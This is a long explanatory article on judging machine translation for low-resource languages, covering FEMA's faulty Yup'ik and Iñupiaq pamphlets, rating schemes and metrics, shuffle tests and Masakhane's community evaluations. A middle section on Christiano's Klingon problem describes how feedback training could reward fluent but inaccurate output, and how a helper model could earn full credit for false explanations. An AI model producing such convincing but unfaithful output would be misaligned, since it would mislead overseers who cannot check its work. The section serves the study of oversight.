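# Evaluating machine translation for low-resource languages when qualified judges are scarce

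## How translations are judged and why judges run short

Machine translation is translation by a computer program. Researchers and buyers traditionally ask people who read both languages to judge its quality. Such people are easy to find for French or Chinese but hard to find for most of the languages that translation programs now cover, and the organisation that needs the translation often employs nobody who could check it.

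The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was in roughly that position in September 2022, after the remnants of Typhoon Merbok damaged villages along Alaska's west coast. It needed to translate instructions for claiming aid into Yugtun, the Central Yup'ik dialect, which about 10,000 people speak in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta, and Iñupiaq, which has about 3,000 speakers farther north. A California contractor, Accent on Languages, supplied the translations. High Country News' *How Alaska Natives are underserved by emergency translation services* reports that the Iñupiaq pamphlet used letters from Inuktitut, a language of northeastern Canada, and that more than half a dozen Yugtun documents consisted of phrases copied from a book of folklore from the Russian Far East. Fortune (2023) reported that one line meant "Tomorrow he will go hunting very early, and will (bring) nothing".

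Journalists at KYUK, the local public radio station, exposed the fault by reading the pages. A FEMA spokesman had thought the Iñupiaq version odd because the script looked like hieroglyphs to him. Someone who cannot read the languages can notice a wrong alphabet, but not that Yup'ik words are jumbled. The contractor refunded $3,385.13.

Those pages came from a book, not a translation program, but a buyer who cannot read the language cannot check machine output either. High Country News' *Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster* reported that three years later, after Typhoon Halong, Prisma International, a company that combines AI with human translators, was recruiting Yup'ik and Iñupiaq speakers for disaster work. FEMA declined to say whether it planned to hire the firm. It now requires a second quality-control review of every translation, which works only if it can find a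 second qualified reader. Minnesota's state government employs six multilingual staff who check drafts they make with ChatGPT. A Hmong text takes them two hours, down from four, according to Route Fifty's *4 questions to ask before turning to AI for translation services* (2026).

### What a judge is asked to do

A machine translation system translates a source text into an output. A reference is a human translation of the same text, used for comparison. Judges usually rate the output's adequacy and fluency. In *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation*, Catalan (2025) defines adequacy as how closely the output matches the source in meaning and use, and fluency as how grammatical and natural the output is.

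A translation can be fluent and still have the wrong meaning. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Meta system for some 1,600 languages, gives raters the example of "Flight to London" translated into Spanish as "Vuelo desde Londres", which means a flight from London. It scores 2 out of 5 under the rating guidelines, but the Spanish is faultless, and a reader who knows no English would see nothing wrong with it. Bad translations used to give some warning because they tended to read badly. A medical translator interviewed by the BBC and quoted in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) thinks errors are now much harder to spot because the text flows so well. She had seen an AI translation turn the symbol for "micro" into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too large.

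Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023), in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, collected ratings for African languages using both common ways to record a judgment, marking errors and giving a score. For adequacy, evaluators saw the source and the output together. They highlighted each error and labelled it as an addition, an omission, a mistranslation or untranslated text. They then scored the whole sentence from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning), with descriptions at 34 and 67 to help keep scores consistent. For fluency, they saw only the output and marked unintelligible passages and errors in grammar, spelling and typography before scoring the sentence in the same way.

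Judges can rate a translation with a number, called a direct assessment (DA), or highlight its errors, called error-span annotation. The best-known scheme for error-span annotation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which also grades each error by severity. A DA score is quick to give but doesn't show the developer where the errors are. Error spans do, but judges need more training to mark them. Wang and colleagues simplified MQM because their evaluators, who were not professional translators, struggled with the full version. Even with the simplified version, some evaluators gave low scores without marking any errors.

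Judges also differ among themselves, and inter-annotator agreement measures how closely their ratings of the same items match. In the African project, at least two evaluators rated each translation. The team discarded translations whose scores differed by more than 34 points, and reported a correlation between evaluators of about 0.80 for adequacy and 0.75 for fluency. Discarding those translations presumably raised both figures.

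### Comparing a metric with a judge

An automatic metric is a program that scores translations. Researchers test a metric by checking whether it ranks translations in the same order as a qualified judge does, and they usually report the agreement as a correlation coefficient. In an invented example with five translations, D is a smooth sentence of the "flight from London" kind.

| Translation | Judge's DA score | Judge's rank | Metric's score | Metric's rank | Rank difference squared |
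|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 1 | 0.78 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 0.74 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 66 | 3 | 0.61 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 30 | 4 | 0.83 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 10 | 5 | 0.40 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, uses only the ranks. Call the difference between the two ranks of a translation *d*. The squared differences add up to 12, and for *n* translations without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 12) / (5 × 24) = 0.4.

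A ρ of 1 means that the two orders match, a ρ of −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and a ρ near 0 means that they are largely unrelated.

The metric and the judge rank the other four translations in the same order. D's reversed meaning alone lowers ρ to 0.4, and D is the translation that someone who trusted the metric would publish. A metric that was slightly wrong about every translation could produce the same ρ. Nor does ρ show whether any of the five is fit to use, because halving all the judge's scores would leave the ranks, and therefore ρ, unchanged.

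Five items are far too few to judge a metric. A metric could rank them in 120 orders, and 31 of those give a ρ of 0.4 or more, so a random ranking would reach that about one time in four. Real studies rate hundreds of sentences per language, and some still report values near 0.4. Wang and colleagues reported 0.441 for the metric they built for African languages, which was the best available at the time.

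The judgments described so far are segment-level, meaning they concern single sentences or passages. System-level judgment ranks whole translation systems by their average scores on a test set. The judge's average for the system that produced A to E is 56.2, so a rival system that averaged 70 on the same source sentences would rank higher. A metric only has to put the two averages in the right order, and its errors on single sentences partly cancel out in an average. It can therefore choose well between systems even if its scores for individual sentences are unreliable. A ministry choosing a supplier needs system-level judgment, but FEMA needed segment-level judgment because it had an aid form to send out.

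### What "low-resource" measures

A low-resource language has little digital text, especially text paired with a translation. Alastruey and colleagues classify languages by their number of paired documents, most of which are single sentences. High-resource languages have more than 50 million pairs, mid-resource languages 1 million to 50 million, low-resource languages 40,000 to 1 million, extremely low-resource languages 1,000 to 40,000, and zero-resource languages fewer than 1,000. Forty thousand pairs is roughly a Bible translation plus one other source.

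The team set the thresholds at 1 million and 40,000 because it saw the quality of its own system's output change at those points. It also found that some languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs translate well, probably because they closely resemble a language with plenty of text.

Low-resource languages can have many speakers. Igbo and Yoruba, both included in the African rating project, have tens of millions each. The project began with more than its final 13 language pairs but dropped the others because it could not find enough evaluators. Where a language has so many speakers, the shortage must come from what the job demands.

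Judges rate written translations, so they must be able to read the language. People who went to school in another language may never have learned to read the one they speak at home. Schooling in another language was once policy in Alaska, where both the state and the federal government prohibited Yugtun and Iñupiaq.

A written language may also have several dialects, spellings or scripts. A judge used to one spelling can mistake another for an error, and a word that is ordinary in one district may look wrong to a reader from another. An organisation with no one who reads the language may not notice that a translation is in a different language. High Country News found that the US Election Assistance Commission's mail-in registration form, which should have been in Yugtun, was in Siberian Yupik, a separate language with a tenth as many speakers.

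A judge must also know the other language in the pair, and Alastruey and colleagues describe a split between generations. Older people who stayed in the countryside speak the local language natively and, in most cases, the country's official language as a second. Younger people who left for the cities speak the official language and often English, but know the local language less well. Neither group is therefore well suited to judging translations from English into the local language.

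The Meta team addresses this by translating from or into a language the speakers know, such as Spanish for Mískito or K'iche'. In its collection of ratings, 118 of the 161 translation directions don't involve English. This helps researchers, who can choose their source texts, but an agency whose forms exist only in English still lacks judges who know both languages.

Being bilingual does not automatically qualify someone to judge translations. Kristi Cruz, an attorney who spoke to High Country News about the FEMA affair, made the same point about translators, and the magazine found no formal certification system for translators. Wang and colleagues accepted only native speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and had each of them rate 20 practice sentences and discuss the results with the others. Such requirements improve the ratings but reduce the number of eligible judges.

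Somebody must also check the judges' work. Alastruey and colleagues bought ratings from several vendors and sent back deliveries in which the raters disagreed too often. They also spot-checked about a tenth of the items by hand, using machine translation where they could. This kind of check is weakest for languages that the software translates poorly, which are also the languages where independent ratings matter most.

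Reaching and paying judges is also difficult. Crowd-work platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk pay by the task and, as Catalan observes, seldom put workers in direct contact with the researchers. This gives speakers of a rare language little reason to stay and improve. People without a reliable internet connection never appear on these platforms. If the older rural speakers are the most proficient, online recruitment probably misses many of the best candidates.

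Developers face the same shortage. Catalan cites a team that entered a system for Spanish, Aragonese, Asturian and Aranese in a 2024 shared task, a public contest between translation systems. The team had automatic scores for its translations but conceded that it could not verify them because no member spoke the languages.

### How many languages have systems, and how many have ratings

Google Translate supports almost 250 languages. Yao (2026) reports in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* that more than a billion people a month use Google for help with translation, and they translate around a trillion words. NLLB-200, an open system from Meta, covers about 200 languages.

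Omnilingual MT covers far more languages. Its developers report "non-trivial performance" when translating from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. That is a low bar, and they say the system understands just over 400 languages "sufficiently well". Translating out of a little-known language is also easier than translating into it. Many of the general models they tested could interpret such languages but, when asked to write them, produced text that hardly resembled the target.

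Public human ratings cover far fewer languages. The largest collection, Met-BOUQuET, comes from the same Meta team and covers 119 language varieties. The next largest in the team's comparison, from the NLLB project, covers 60. Even with no overlap, the two would cover only 179, about a ninth of 1,600. The sample also leans towards languages that systems can handle. In several translation directions involving extremely low-resource languages, the team stopped rating after more than 80% of the first batch received the lowest possible score, and it left those directions out of the second round.

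Error-span annotation is even scarcer. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a test set for metrics, pairs English with nine other languages. For four of them (Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Sinhala), no MQM data existed for training a metric, even though Vietnamese and Indonesian are widely spoken. The languages the test set could include also depended partly on the supply of native-speaking volunteers.

Evaluators who cannot get an expert judge have three substitutes. They can recruit more widely among speakers, as Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, does through the language communities. A user who reads only the source language can try a round-trip check, which means translating the output back and comparing the result with the original. A program can also score the output. BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that the output shares with a reference translation. COMET predicts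 the rating a human would give, but it learned to do so from human ratings, which don't exist for most low-resource languages. A general language model can also be prompted for a rating.

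## Theory: can a translator be checked when nobody reads both languages?

Evaluators trust community raters, round-trip checks and automatic metrics when their results agree with the judgments of people who read both languages. A few theorists have asked how anyone could check a translator if no such people existed. No agency is likely to face exactly that situation, but studying it helps show what information only a bilingual can provide and what can be learned from text alone.

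### Christiano's Klingon problem

Paul Christiano (2020), in *“Unsupervised” translation as a safety problem*, imagines having plenty of text in both English and Klingon, which stands in for any alien language. None of the Klingon comes with a translation, and nobody speaks both languages. An engineer trains GPT, a language model that learns by predicting the next word, on the mixture until it is fluent in both.

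Christiano argues that such a model in some sense "knows" quite a lot about both languages, so it should be able to restate a Klingon sentence in English, or at least explain it. For a word with no English equivalent, a good answer might be that the word names a small animal, probably something like a frog. Getting the model to give its best answer is difficult because training requires a score for each attempt, and nobody can supply a correct score.

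Programs had already learned to translate without paired text. Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, trained a model to convert sentences from two languages into a shared numerical form and to rebuild sentences in either language from it. It scored 32.8 BLEU on one English–French test set and 15.1 on another. Christiano finds such methods impressive but unsatisfying because they can't provide a measure of confidence or an explanation of a difficult expression, and there is no real reason to think they use everything a fluent model has learned. They also don't solve the checking problem. BLEU requires human reference translations, so Lample and colleagues still needed a bilingual's work to test a model trained without it.

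Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People compare two answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. If the task is to explain a Klingon sentence in English, a rater who doesn't know Klingon can't tell which of two explanations is more accurate. The rater would presumably choose the better-written one, so the model would learn to write well but not necessarily to translate accurately.

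Debate is a proposed way to help a judge who knows less than the models. Two models defend opposing answers, in the hope that their disagreement breaks down into smaller questions until the judge can settle one. In Christiano's counterexample, one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". They could cite passages that contain the word, but each passage is weak evidence, so the judge would have to average over many. The debaters would also have to agree on what the rest of a passage means before interpreting the word in it, and that may be no easier than the original question. The models may also be unable to produce the passages, just as someone who speaks Spanish and English can't list the conversations that taught them a particular word's shade of meaning.

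Christiano chose translation as a concrete example of a wider problem, in which a model has learned intuitions that only a large amount of data supports. Hiring raters who know more helps only as long as some human has the relevant knowledge.

### The helper proposal and the replies to it

Christiano suggests, as a "vague hope", training a second model, the helper, to explain what Klingon phrases mean while GPT trains on Klingon. From time to time, a human who knows no Klingon reads a phrase and the helper's explanations, then guesses the next word. Training adjusts the helper to improve these guesses. The human then uses the same helper to judge proposed translations into English, and those judgments provide the missing score for training a translator.

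Nobody can check whether an explanation is right, so the proposal instead checks guesses about the next word against the text. Christiano admits that this leaves a gap, because many different helpers could produce good guesses, including another copy of the Klingon model that simply passes its predictions to the human. To exclude such helpers, the engineer needs a prior, meaning a ranking of possible helpers by how plausible they are before seeing the data. Christiano had no credible way to write one down for programs this complex.

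A commenter illustrated the gap with a list of fruit in which the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could tell the human the word or invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either way, the human guesses correctly but learns nothing reliable about the text. Another reader thought wrong meanings would eventually lead the human to wrong guesses, but wondered whether that would happen often enough to correct the helper. The pineapple example suggests it might not, because the helper receives the full score for a false explanation.

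Others proposed ways around the problem. In one, each debater writes a complete English–Klingon dictionary, and a judge decides which is more useful for understanding a randomly chosen passage. Christiano replied that repeated debates over whole dictionaries would take too many resources, that a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is still a mediocre translator, and that the best measure of "useful" is probably how well the dictionary helps someone predict the next word. Changing the proposal to address these objections turns the dictionary back into the helper. He conceded that he had been a little too pessimistic about translation, where a crude prior that the helper should mostly explain what terms mean might be enough.

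The same commenter suggested having GPT continue a sentence such as "The researchers analyzed the Klingon phrase and concluded it roughly means". Christiano answered that this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon. Even if the model could translate better than those researchers, nothing in the prompt would lead it to do so.

### Does fluency in two languages bring translation with it?

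Christiano's argument depends on a model learning how two languages correspond from texts that nobody has matched. Ordinary web text is a poor test of this because it contains bilingual pages. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish, once with ordinary web text and once without any document that mixed the two languages. Mixed documents made up only about 2% of the text, but removing them lowered the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Scores for reasoning and for understanding text in either language hardly changed. Restoring only the documents that contained translations raised BLEU to 20.2.

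Part of the collapse came from models not translating at all. When asked for German, the models trained without bilingual text produced it in 44% of cases and mostly repeated the English in the rest. The German they did write tended to lose detail. The translation of "The students should receive a grant immediately" omitted "immediately", and "kids" became "family". Shao and colleagues found that matching sentences in the two languages were still close together in the models' internal states, but matching words had moved farther apart.

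This partly supports Christiano's premise. The models had learned roughly which sentences correspond, but not the fine distinctions his example depends on, such as great versus minor success. These were small models (1.35 billion parameters) of closely related European languages, so larger models might do better, and results might be worse for more distant languages.

Two other studies are more encouraging. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), fine-tuning multilingual models on Xhosa text without translations produced a large share of the improvement that paired text gave. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that had each seen only one language. The models' internal representations of the same sentences had similar geometry, even between English and Swahili or Amharic. However, the team used sentences paired with their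 translations to compute the rotation that converts one model's representations into another's. Without someone who reads both languages, an engineer would know that a rotation probably exists but would still have to find it.

### When text alone is enough

*On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation* (2020) proves that, without assumptions about how the texts arise, learning a representation common to all languages cannot in general recover the true translator, even if one exists. Any positive result therefore requires assumptions about the languages.

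Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, work out what might suffice. Their motivating case is sperm whales. They define a correct translation as the one that a hypothetical "mermaid", fluent in both English and whale, would give. The learner has source texts x₁ to x_m and a family of possible translators f. It also has a prior ρ, which assigns each English text a probability of being something a whale might mean. A language model could supply one. The learner chooses the translator that minimises

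Σ log(1 / ρ(f(xᵢ))),

in other words, the one whose outputs are jointly most plausible.

The method works because one wrong word usually causes problems elsewhere in the translation. Suppose a whale says in one sentence that it has returned from the reef, and in the next that there were many sea turtles at the reef. If a translator renders "reef" as "ocean basin" in only the first sentence, the English text is about 10,000 times less probable than the correct one, by GPT-3's estimate. Using "ocean basin" in both sentences restores consistency but puts the turtles on the deep ocean floor, which is also improbable. The translator could change the turtles too, but over enough texts such changes should produce something that the prior excludes.

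The proofs rely on strong assumptions. Different source texts must have different translations, the mermaid's translator must be in the family, and the prior must never give a true translation a probability of zero. The theorems also don't cover how long the search for the best translator would take.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove error bounds for two simplified kinds of language. In the first, every sentence states a relation between two things, such as "sharks eat salmon", and the learner matches the web of relations in one language to the web in the other. The error is at most of the order of

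log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m),

where n is the number of things English can name, r the number the source language can name, d the average number of relations per thing and α the extent to which the two webs agree. More text shrinks only the second term. The first depends on how richly connected the language is, so a complex language is easier to decipher than a simple one with the same overlap.

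The second kind has no grammar. In both languages, a shared fraction α of conceivable texts is nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and the learner rejects translators that produce nonsense. If α is 0.01 and the translator replaces each of 100,000 words with another, the formal bound calls for about 6.3 billion source texts for an error rate below 10%. At the largest α that the theorem allows, it calls for 126 million. Fewer may be enough in practice, but low-resource languages have far less digital text than either figure.

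The guarantee does not cover some errors, however much text is available. Goldwasser and colleagues call these plausible ambiguities, and give the example of a translator that swaps "left" and "right". If the swap never produces an impossible sentence, the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will reject it. They also describe two beings who converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Even if a conversation seems natural, a left-right swap in medical instructions could lead a patient to treat the wrong eye.

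### The shuffle test

That theory covers how a learner can choose a translator, but not how to check whether the chosen one is any good. Three of the four researchers behind it, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, later proposed a test in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (2025). The paper begins with an article in Santali, a language of India, and three proposed English translations. The first is about the scriptures of the Sarna faith, the second about a railway line in Patna, and the third about children and wild animals. All three are readable, but a reader who doesn't know Santali can't tell that the article is about the railway.

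Their remedy is to cut the source into segments, such as paragraphs or turns in a conversation, and to translate each one without showing the translator the others. A judge then sees the translated segments in their original order and in a shuffled order, and picks the more coherent version. If the source tells a connected story and the translator preserves its content, the judge should usually prefer the original order. A translator that invents each segment cannot make the inventions fit together. When GPT-3.5 translated the railway article paragraph by paragraph, it produced text about a forest fire, an uprising, a complaint about inequality, a history of councils of elders, a thirsty crow and a man who lies to a tiger.

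For a translation T with segments t₁ to t_k, the loss is

ℓ(T) = (1 / (k! − 1)) Σ ρ(T, πT),

where π runs over every reordering except the original. Here ρ stands for the judge's verdict: 1 if the shuffled version πT seems more plausible than T, and 0 if it does not. The score is the share of comparisons that the original order wins, or 1 − ℓ.

Suppose a translation has three segments: (1) "Heavy rain fell on the hills all night." (2) "By morning the river had covered the bridge." (3) "The children waited three days to cross." These can be arranged in six orders, which leaves five to compare with the original order.

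| Shuffled order | Judge prefers | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | original | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | shuffled | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | original | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | original | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | original | 0 |

The loss is 1/5 = 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A purely invented translation should score about 0.5 on average, but a judge who tossed a coin for each of the five comparisons would still give a score of 0.8 or better 6 times in 32, so a tester needs many texts. The results in the table would also be the same if the source had said "three weeks".

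### Watching compared with asking

Biologists test ideas about animal calls by playing recordings back to the animals, which can frighten them or disrupt their feeding. Paradise and colleagues asked how much a learner loses by only listening. For a human language, the nearest equivalent to a playback experiment is probably asking a speaker a question.

Their first theorem is a standard result from learning theory. Pick the translator with the lowest average loss on m observed texts from a family F. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true average loss exceeds the best in the family by no more than

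√(2 ln(|F| / δ) / m).

For the comparison they treat interaction generously and suppose that n experiments identify the best translator in a family F_n exactly. If each experiment reveals *b* bits about which translator that is, an observation costs a fraction ε of an experiment and the observer gets 1/*c* of the experimenter's budget, then with 99% probability the observer's translator is worse by at most

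√(εc(3b/2 + 10/n)).

Suppose each experiment reveals one bit and costs as much as 2,400 observations, and the observer has a quarter of the experimenter's budget. The observer can then collect 600 texts for every experiment. With ε = 1/2400, *c* = 4, *b* = 1 and a large *n*, the gap is √(6/2400) = 0.05 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. Paradise and colleagues conclude that listening is good enough while nobody can translate whale communication even roughly, and that experiments may become worthwhile once translators are fairly accurate.

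Both learners aim at the same loss. When that is the shuffle loss, the theorem shows that the observer's translator does nearly as well on the shuffle test, but the proof doesn't address whether a low shuffle loss goes with correct translation. The comparison also leaves out the main reason to ask a speaker, who could immediately point out that the translator has swapped left and right, though Paradise and colleagues do list fine distinctions among the cases where interaction may be especially valuable. Finally, a language with a small written record is unlikely to have the 600 texts needed per question.

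### Fifteen models and twenty languages

To check whether the test tracks translation quality, Paradise and colleagues took ten articles from each of ten small Wikipedias, including those in Tulu, Dhivehi, Lao, Uighur, Santali and Yakut. Fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, translated the first six paragraphs of each article into English, one paragraph at a time. Six paragraphs have 719 alternative orders, so the team sampled ten and showed each alongside the original order twice, swapping their positions because some models favour whichever text comes first. For comparison, a language model scored each translation against the English Wikipedia article on the same subject.

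A language model also did the judging, which would not have worked a few years earlier. GPT-3.5 picked the true paragraph order of untranslated English articles 61% of the time and GPT-5 did so 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The second experiment used ten languages that GPT-5 invented to be as unlike human languages as possible. The speakers of one are beings that split into up to 64 stone shards and talk by seismic waves. Here the segments were sentences, and the translating model received a long description of the language and its speakers along with the text.

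| Correlation between shuffle score and reference-based score | Small Wikipedias | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Single articles | 0.54 | – |
| Averages for each translating model | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Averages for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The correlation rises from 0.54 for single articles to 0.96 for whole systems because averaging over articles removes noise, just as averaging over sentences does in the move from segment-level to system-level judgment. Some of that noise comes from Wikipedia articles that share a subject but aren't translations of each other. For a single article, the shuffle score accounts for less than a third of the variation in the yardstick (0.54² is 0.29). The high system-level figure also reflects the range of models, which ran from poor to excellent. Almost any sensible measure would put GPT-5 above GPT-3.5, but a buyer choosing between two good systems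 would find them harder to rank.

The correlation of 0.86 between language averages is based on ten points, which by the usual approximation is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.50 and 0.97. The invented languages are a weaker test than their unfamiliarity suggests, because the translators had a grammar and word list to consult. GPT-5 also created the languages, the texts and the reference translations, and then took part as a translator.

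### What the test can miss

No human rated any of these translations for accuracy. The benchmark was a language model's comparison of two English texts, so the correlations show that one automatic score agrees with another. The model had access to an independent English account of the subject, which makes it fairly good at detecting a translation that drifts to unrelated topics such as crows and tigers. It is less clear that it would detect a wrong date. Nobody has yet shown that the shuffle score correlates with ratings by people who read Santali.

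The test has an advantage in detecting wholesale invention. When Paradise and colleagues had a model rate whole-article translations without shuffling or references, GPT-4o-mini's translations scored higher than GPT-5's. More than 94% of each model's translations received at least 90 points out of 100, but many of GPT-4o-mini's in that group scored 0 when compared with the English article.

Shuffling paragraphs can miss smaller errors. GPT-5's paragraph-by-paragraph translation of the railway article stays on topic throughout and would presumably do well. But it describes a minister laying two new roads because of a "Naga movement" and dates the start of work on a new track to July 2005. GPT-5's other translation of the same article contains neither detail and gives July 2004 as the turning point. At least one version is wrong, and shuffling paragraphs wouldn't reveal which.

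A translator can even pass while conveying almost nothing. Paradise and colleagues point out that if every segment begins with a number, a program that translates only the numbers could get a perfect score. They expect that anyone who looked at the output would notice. Dates and words like "then" and "finally" are subtler clues to order, so a translator that got those right but much of the rest wrong would be harder to spot.

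The opposite failure occurs when order carries no meaning. The paper's example is a herd of cows that keep repeating "I'm here. Where are you?" A perfect translation of that exchange would score about 0.5. A correct translation of a price list, a set of safety warnings or a form might score the same, and agencies often need such texts translated.

Coherence is still worth measuring, because ordinary ratings can overlook it. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) had ten professional translators rate Korean translations of English documents. Some came from a single system, and others were patchworks of segments from several. The average scores were practically the same, 86.1 for the consistent documents and 86.9 for the patchworks, and none of 14 automatic metrics gave the patchworks lower scores. When raters were instead shown two versions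 of a passage and asked which was the work of one consistent translator, they chose correctly in 87.3% of trials. The shuffle test also uses direct comparison, but a patchwork would probably pass it, since each segment still conveys its part of the source in the right place.

The shuffle experiments only tested translation into English, where language models are excellent judges of order. An agency that translates its own forms into Yugtun would need a judge that can recognise a coherent sequence of Yugtun paragraphs. If a model could do that reliably, Yugtun would already be much less short of judges. The agency could translate the output back into English first, but it would then be testing two translations at once, as in any round trip.

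## Evaluation run by language communities

The shuffle test suits languages that nobody can both read and translate, but many speakers of Yoruba and Igbo also read English. The teams that build translation systems have had few ways to reach them. In 2018, only five of 2,695 institutional affiliations at the five major language-technology conferences were African, according to a count cited in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020).

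Masakhane, the network behind that study, aimed to let speakers run the whole process. It grew out of the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine learning school, and recruited through universities, meetups, Twitter and the press. It had no entry requirements, and within a year more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined. Most of the 37 people who answered a voluntary survey in February 2020 were undergraduates.

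Nekoto and colleagues divide the work of machine translation into several jobs. Content creators write the original texts, translators translate them, and curators decide which go into a dataset. Technologists train the models and evaluators measure the results. When outsiders curate a dataset for a low-resource language, they often can't tell that a text is misspelt or paired with the wrong translation.

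Masakhane's members could take any of these jobs and move between them. A member who joined to get teaching material in their own language could follow a tutorial and train a model on free computing time. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a technologist obtain parliamentary texts that were public but hard to find in internal tools. In Namibia, a member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

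The group published 45 benchmarks, each a trained model with its test score, covering more than 30 African languages. Participants picked the languages they cared about, so a language without a volunteer got no benchmark. Most of the models were trained on JW300, a collection of missionary texts, and the test sentences came from the same collection.

### Correcting translations in 2020

Eleven community members volunteered to check translations from English into nine languages, a little under a third of those covered. Nekoto and colleagues wanted to know how well the models would translate non-religious text, so they chose a COVID-19 survey with 39 questions and statements, and extracts from TED talks. The volunteers corrected the translations instead of scoring them because corrections show which errors a system makes, and the team considered direct assessment too expensive to calibrate.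 People could also use the corrected survey immediately. The volunteers worked through 707 translations in ten days, often asking family or friends for the best wording.

The team summarised the corrections as a human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected version. If an evaluator changes three words to produce a ten-word sentence, the HTER is 0.3. A perfect translation scores 0, and the rate exceeds 1 when the edits outnumber the words in the corrected version.

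| Language | Sentence pairs in training | BLEU on religious text | HTER, COVID-19 survey | HTER, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 1.11 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 0.92 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 1.26 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.1 | 0.71 and 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
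| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 0.53 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 0.32 |

The BLEU scores made most of the models look better than they were. The Dendi model's score of 22.3 suggests a poor system that gets some things right, but the evaluator made more edits than there were words in the corrected survey. Against that corrected version, the output scored only 0.27 BLEU. A corrected version starts from the output and should share more words with it than an independent translation would, so a score this close to zero means the evaluator kept almost nothing.

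Part of the drop must come from the change of subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate a fault in BLEU. A health agency would still have learned little from the published score about how the system would handle its questionnaire. Nekoto and colleagues found the amount of training text a better guide. Across the seven languages in the survey, the HTER ranking correlates with the ranking by amount of training text at ρ = 0.93 and with the BLEU ranking at 0.71. With only seven languages, that difference could be due to chance.

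Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training text and similar BLEU scores, but the Igbo survey needed far more correction. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to dialect. Igbo has many varieties, the training text and the output mixed them, and the evaluator had to choose one. Igbo evaluators also had to find a way to type accented letters without a suitable keyboard and decide whether words like "data" should stay in English. They used Igbo news websites to settle some of these questions.

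Dialect can't easily explain why the two languages scored almost the same on the TED talks. The odd figure is Yoruba's 0.09 on the survey, where the evaluator changed almost no words. Either the system did unusually well on those 39 items or the evaluator was unusually tolerant, and one person's corrections aren't enough to tell which. Only the Hausa survey had two people correct the same text. Their average edit rates were similar, but their judgments of individual sentences correlated at just 0.56.

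Nekoto and colleagues present the evaluation as showing what a community can do, and judge the project by its participants, languages and publications. For many of these languages, it was the first human evaluation of a translation system. They had no hired translators to compare the volunteers with. The study is good evidence that speakers can evaluate translations quickly once someone brings them together, but much less evidence that their evaluations were accurate.

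### From corrections to ratings

AfriMTE, the rating project by Wang and colleagues, kept Masakhane's recruiting method but replaced corrections with scores and simplified error marking. In the practice round, speakers found almost no errors in the French and Swahili translations, so the team switched both languages to a weaker translation system to produce more errors for them to mark.

The evaluators seem to have understood the simplified scheme. After the team excluded low scores that had no marked errors, the number of errors in a sentence correlated with its adequacy score at −0.79. The evaluators' marks and scores were therefore consistent with each other, though they could still have missed the same mistake in both.

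The released test set has 250 rated translations for French and only 120 for Igbo, probably in large part because the team discarded translations whose scores differed too much. If so, the rule removed many of the sentences on which Igbo speakers disagree, and some of those disagreements may have been about dialect. The team also reported agreement on adequacy as a single figure for the whole project, which doesn't show which languages had low agreement.

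### Two judges per language

*SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement separately for each language. Its dataset, SSA-MTE, covers translation into 13 African languages: nine from English, three from French, and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, from Portuguese. The texts are news articles, mostly translated by six systems. The published dataset has more than 63,000 ratings, though another description gives a figure of over 73,000. The agreement figures below are from the 63,000-rating version.

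The team paid two bilingual native speakers with university degrees for each language pair. Candidates first rated 22 translations, two of which were repeats. The team looked for scores that didn't match the marked errors, such as 100 for a sentence with an error, and checked that candidates scored the repeats within five points of their first attempt. The two speakers chosen also had to score at least 80% of the test items within 20 points of each other. For most languages, they then divided 6,300 translations between them and both rated 300 of these so the team could measure their agreement.

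Li and colleagues measured it with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For two judges it is

ICC = (B − E) / B,

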